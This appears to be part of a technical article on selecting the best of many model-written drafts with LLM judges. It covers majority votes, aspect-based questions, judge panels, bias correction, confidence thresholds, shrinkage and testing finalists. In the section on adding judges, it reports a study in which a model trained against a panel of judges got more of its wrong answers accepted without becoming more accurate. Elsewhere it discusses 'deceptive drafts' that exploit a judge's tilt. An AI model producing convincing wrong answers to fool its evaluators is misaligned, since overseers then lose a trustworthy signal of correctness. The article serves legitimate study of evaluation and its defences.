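| Judge solves the problem first | Trust in plausible wrong answers | A judge able to solve it |
| Correction for a feature | A known tilt | Trusted labels or rewritten drafts |
| Acting only on confident verdicts | Mistakes the judge has doubts about | Another way to settle the rest |
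| Smaller pool | Judge errors of every kind | Fewer excellent drafts |
| Shrinkage | The inflated estimate, seldom the regret | Knowledge of the noise |
| Testing the finalists | Judge errors of every kind | Real tests |

### Asking the same judge again

Suppose a judge picks the better of two drafts with probability p, independently each time. A majority of five verdicts is right with probability

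10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

At p = 0.7, the chances of getting three, four and five correct verdicts out of five are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so a majority vote raises accuracy from 70% to 84%. At p = 0.4, the chances are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, so the vote lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%. In a knockout of 64 drafts, 10% of them correct, a judge with p = 0.4 picks a correct winner 2.9% of the time with one verdict per match and 0.8% of the time with five.

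For most judges, p is probably above one half on some pairs and below it on others. If p is 0.7 on four-fifths of pairs and 0.4 on the rest, taking the majority of five votes raises overall accuracy from 64% to 73%. But accuracy falls on the difficult fifth, and its share of all mistakes rises from a third to a half.

The harm grows with the size of the pool. In the earlier example, where 10% of drafts were good and 1% were deceptive, a deceptive draft won 80% of its matches against the others. With five verdicts per match, it wins 94%, and a good draft also wins 94% of its matches against ordinary ones. The table shows how often a good draft wins the knockout.

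| Pool size | One verdict per match | Five verdicts per match |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 33% | 47% |
| 32 | 56% | 71% |
| 64 | 64% | 63% |
| 128 | 66% | 44% |
| 1,024 | 37% | 1% |

Repeating each comparison raises the best attainable result, but overoptimization begins at a smaller number of candidates. A user who adds verdicts to a large tournament without entering fewer candidates may get a worse winner at five times the cost.

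### Five questions instead of one question five times

Guan and Du ran their knockout of eight answers in three versions. The first asked the judging model one general question per match: which solution was better? The second asked that question five times and took the majority. The full method asked five questions about different aspects, which took the same number of calls as the second version. These are the results for GPT-5.2's answers, in per cent except in the last row.

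| Task | One general question | Same question five times | Five aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 66.7 | 69.3 | 82.7 |
| HMMT mathematics | 28.0 | 31.2 | 39.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10.3 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| Legal chess moves | 59.3 | 61.7 | 70.0 |
| Quality of chess move, in pawns | 1.31 | 1.52 | 1.98 |

On the four right-or-wrong tasks, repetition added about 2 percentage points on average, and switching to aspects added almost 9 more. The order was the same on every task for Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. Switching to aspects added less for Gemini than for GPT-5.2, except on Humanity's Last Exam, where it added 6.3 points for Gemini and 4.0 for GPT-5.2. Evidently, repeating a judgment does not correct most of the judge's errors.

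Guan and Du attribute the gain to the variety of the criteria. The aspect questions also tell the model how to check, for example by working step by step or looking for mistakes, so better instructions may explain part of the gain. When they removed aspects one at a time, accuracy fell on all five tasks, which suggests that the gain did not come from a single good question.

### Adding other judges

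Three judges that are each right 70% of the time reach 78% by majority vote if their errors are independent. If they err on the same pairs, the vote stays at 70%.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a model against a panel of three judges, which puts the panel under much heavier pressure than a tournament vote does. The model, a small Qwen, answered school mathematics problems in a format that left it little room to reason, and only about a fifth of its answers were right. Judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families accepted or rejected each answer without seeing the solution, and training rewarded the model for answers that all three accepted. The share of its wrong answers that passed the panel rose from 41% to 73%, while its true accuracy did not change. A larger Qwen judge that had no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers, up from 56% to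 85%.

Zhou also proves that no ordinary voting rule avoids this problem. Suppose every judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, and the judges' verdicts are otherwise independent. Then, under any rule where an extra vote in favour never hurts an answer and a unanimous vote accepts it, the panel almost always accepts a wrong answer that each judge almost always accepts.

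Shared mistakes were only part of the problem. In a related run that used only the Qwen judge for training, all three judges accepted the same 581 wrong answers. Independent judges with the same acceptance rates would still have all accepted about 497, nearly half of the wrong answers, because each judge accepted most of them.

Training can increase convincing errors more than selection from a fixed pool can, because it changes the model that writes the answers. Such errors can become more common with every round, whereas picking one of N drafts makes any given error at most N times as likely. Zhou tested selection alone by having a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judge them itself. With one candidate, the judge accepted about 47% of programs, and 27% passed hidden tests. When the judge chose among 16, it accepted about 88% of the winners, and 29% passed.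 The judge's approval had become nearly useless as a sign of correctness, but the winner was no worse than a random program. All these judges accepted or rejected single answers, so the study doesn't measure how a panel of pairwise judges would do.

### Solving the problem before judging

A judge that sees a plausible answer tends to accept it. After training, Zhou's Qwen judge accepted 72% of wrong answers even when the prompt told it to redo the calculation. When it had to write down its own answer before using the candidate's, it accepted 1.2%. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so it cannot accept wrong answers more often than it fails those problems.

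Having the judge commit to its own solution first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. On the coding problems, the smallest judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, and committing to them widened the gap between its approval and the test results from 59 to 64 percentage points. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, the gap shrank from 38 to 23 points.

In a tournament, the judge could solve the problem once and use that answer in every match. This would take little compute, but a mistake in the answer would affect every match. Open-ended writing has no single answer to reuse, and Zhou leaves that case to future work.

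### Telling a tilt from quality

If the judge favours elaborate drafts, it seems natural to estimate the size of this preference from its verdicts and subtract it. Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot provide the estimate. Their model gives the log-odds that the judge prefers draft a, shown first, to draft b as

θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ.

Here θ is a draft's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate draft and 0 for a plain one, c is the judge's tilt towards elaboration, and κ is its preference for the first position. Adding any number δ to the quality of every elaborate draft and subtracting δ from c leaves all the predicted verdicts the same, because the two changes cancel in every comparison. For example, the model predicts the same verdicts for an elaborate draft with a quality of 1 and a tilt of 1.5 in its favour as for one with a quality of 2.5 and no tilt.

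More data doesn't reduce this error. Xu and colleagues fitted 48 sets of real verdicts equally well whatever value they chose for c, even with 26 times as many comparisons. A program can correct for position bias by showing the judge the same pair in both orders, but the preference for elaboration remains. In their tests, a majority vote over both orders found no more of the best answers than plain win counts did.

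A program can still get an answer by assuming that elaborate drafts are no better than plain ones on average. In pools built to satisfy this assumption, the correction raised the share of the five best answers that Llama 3.1 8B found from 50% to 82%, and four other cheap judges gained 20 to 27 percentage points. On a set of machine-written summaries, where people rated longer ones higher, it lowered the share from 52% to 43%. In one simulation, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and elaboration reached about 0.45, and in other settings the limit ranged from 0.22 to 0.60.

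Xu and colleagues tested two ways to supply the missing information:

- **Two versions of the same content.** If a plain and an elaborate version share one quality, θ cancels when they meet, and the verdict depends only on c and κ. With 40 contents in two versions each, the best value of c made the verdicts e¹⁷³ times as probable as the worst value within one unit of it. This works only if the rewriting really leaves quality unchanged.
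- **Trusted comparisons.** The program applies the correction only if it agrees with a few reliable verdicts at least as well as plain win counts do. With ten or more such verdicts, the program never switched the correction on in a pool where it would have done harm, although with 60 pools the true rate could be as high as 6%. With 40, it switched the correction on in 59% of the pools where it was useful. Those 40 verdicts cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's own work on a pool.

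A user can also counteract a judge's bias without measuring it. Guan and Du added a question about conciseness to their five aspects and gave it as many as three votes. The winning mathematics solutions became 8% to 16% shorter, and accuracy never fell by more than three problems. The user still needs to know that the extra length adds nothing useful.

### Acting only on confident verdicts

ForeCritic, the judge of machine-learning programs, gives a probability with each verdict. Lee and colleagues found that this probability was at least 0.9 for 38% of pairs, and that ForeCritic was right on 95.2% of them. Those pairs contained only about 9% of its mistakes. It was right on about 70% of the remaining pairs.

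A confidence threshold doesn't improve any individual verdict, so the selection procedure also needs a way to handle doubtful pairs. ForeAgent's tournament keeps both programs in a doubtful pair and adds up each program's probabilities over all its matches. When a round produces no confident elimination, the agent runs the program with the highest total.

The judge's probabilities must also match how often it is right. The same model was right in 54.5% of pairs, with an average confidence of 89%, before Lee and colleagues trained it on real outcomes. After training, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, and by about 4 on new programs from ForeAgent's searches.

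When a judge states no probability, a divided vote may still indicate doubt. Guan and Du found that narrow majorities were one of two recurring causes in matches that eliminated a correct answer, so extra verdicts are probably most useful in close matches. However, doubt is a poor guide to bias, because a judge with a strong bias toward a confident tone will show little doubt in the verdicts that tone decided.

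### A smaller pool or a better-trained judge

Choosing from fewer drafts limits every kind of judge error in the winner and saves money, but it also excludes some excellent drafts. The largest useful pool grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons used to train the judge. A developer can look for the pool size that gives the best winners by running the selection at several sizes on questions with known answers. If there are few such questions, the size that looks best will do so partly by chance.

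Training the judge on real outcomes can reduce this error much more. ForeCritic's training took 33 GPU-hours, not counting the program runs it learned from, and raised accuracy from 54.5% to 79.4%. On pairs in which both programs were new to the judge, accuracy was 71.5%. In the normal model, the rise to 79.4% cuts judge error's share of the winner's lead from 98% to 36%. Letting an untrained model of the same size reason before answering raised its accuracy only from 52.8% to 53.1%.

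### Shrinking the winner's record

Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as uncertain and combining it with a prior, which is a belief about the options' values held before the analysis. In the normal model, this moves every score towards the pool's mean m:

corrected score = m + ρ² × (score − m).

With 64 drafts and ρ² at one half, the winner's average estimated lead shrinks from 16.6 points to 8.3, which is its average true lead. This removes the expected disappointment but not the regret, because the same draft still wins.

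Shrinkage can change which draft wins when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the pool's mean is 70, and the true values and the errors in single grades each have a standard deviation of 5 points. A draft with one grade of 91 has a corrected score of 80.5, so it should lose to a draft that averages 86 over five independent grades, which has a corrected score of 83.3. With heavy-tailed errors, a proper correction can rank an extreme score below a moderately high one, because the extreme score is more likely to be a mistake.

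The correction's accuracy depends on the prior. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post by Luke Muehlhauser, recommends the correction, but one reader objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use.

In a league, a program can shrink win rates instead of scores, for example by adding five wins and five losses to each draft's record. Nine wins in ten matches then give an estimated win rate of 70%, while 17 wins in 20 give 73%, so the draft with the lower raw win rate ranks higher. In a knockout, every champion has a perfect record, so the estimate has to come from the judge's accuracy and the quality of the pool. If 10% of drafts are correct and the judge is right 70% of the time, a champion with six straight wins has only a 50% chance of being correct. None of these corrections removes the effect of a judge's preference for a particular feature, because that preference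 raises a draft's win rate just as quality does.

### Rating first and comparing later

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) combines ratings and comparisons in one model. Each candidate has a hidden value, and every answer from an evaluator updates the estimates for all the candidates. If A beats B, C beats D and then B beats C, the last result also raises the estimate for A and lowers the one for D, although neither took part. The model starts from a prior and moves away from it only as far as the results justify, so it shrinks the estimates even without scores.

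Ratings and comparisons are useful at different stages. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes little effort and shows roughly how good a candidate is, but it separates close candidates poorly, and evaluators may differ in what they think deserves a thumbs-up. Comparisons separate close candidates well, but many early comparisons are wasted on pairs of weak candidates. Goldberger and Rudi's algorithm therefore tends to start with ratings and move on to comparisons among the contenders. It chooses the questions that most reduce the expected loss from picking the wrong candidates, relative to the effort they require. In simulations, it beat the few existing methods for this problem.

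Rating the drafts before running a knockout can reduce the number of readings, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 10% of 64 drafts are correct, and the judge picks the correct draft 70% of the time when only one of a pair is correct, with independent errors each time. If the judge first rates every draft and keeps the highest-rated quarter, about 20% of those 16 are correct. A knockout among them then gives a correct winner about 52% of the time after 94 readings in total, compared with 50% after 126 readings for a knockout of all 64. The saving depends on independent errors, because a judge that favors a confident tone may do so at both stages.

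### Testing the finalists

Lee and colleagues prove that a prediction calculated from what the judge has already read cannot beat the best decision possible from that material. Running a program, checking a proof or asking an expert adds new evidence.

Testing several finalists is better than testing only the champion, which measures the champion's true quality but provides no replacement if it fails. In the example where 10% of drafts are correct and the judge is right 70% of the time, one knockout of 64 drafts gives a correct winner 50% of the time. Splitting the drafts into four knockouts of 16 produces at least one correct champion 78% of the time, and eight knockouts of eight do so 89% of the time. If a reliable test then identifies a correct champion, the user gets a correct draft at these higher rates, with slightly fewer matches but four or eight tests.

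Such a test also helps when the judge has a tilt, provided the test doesn't share the judge's preference. In the pool with 10% good and 1% deceptive drafts, a single knockout of 1,024 drafts picks a good one 37% of the time, while eight knockouts of 128 almost always produce at least one good champion. A noisy test would bring back some of the curse, because part of the best result would again be due to luck.
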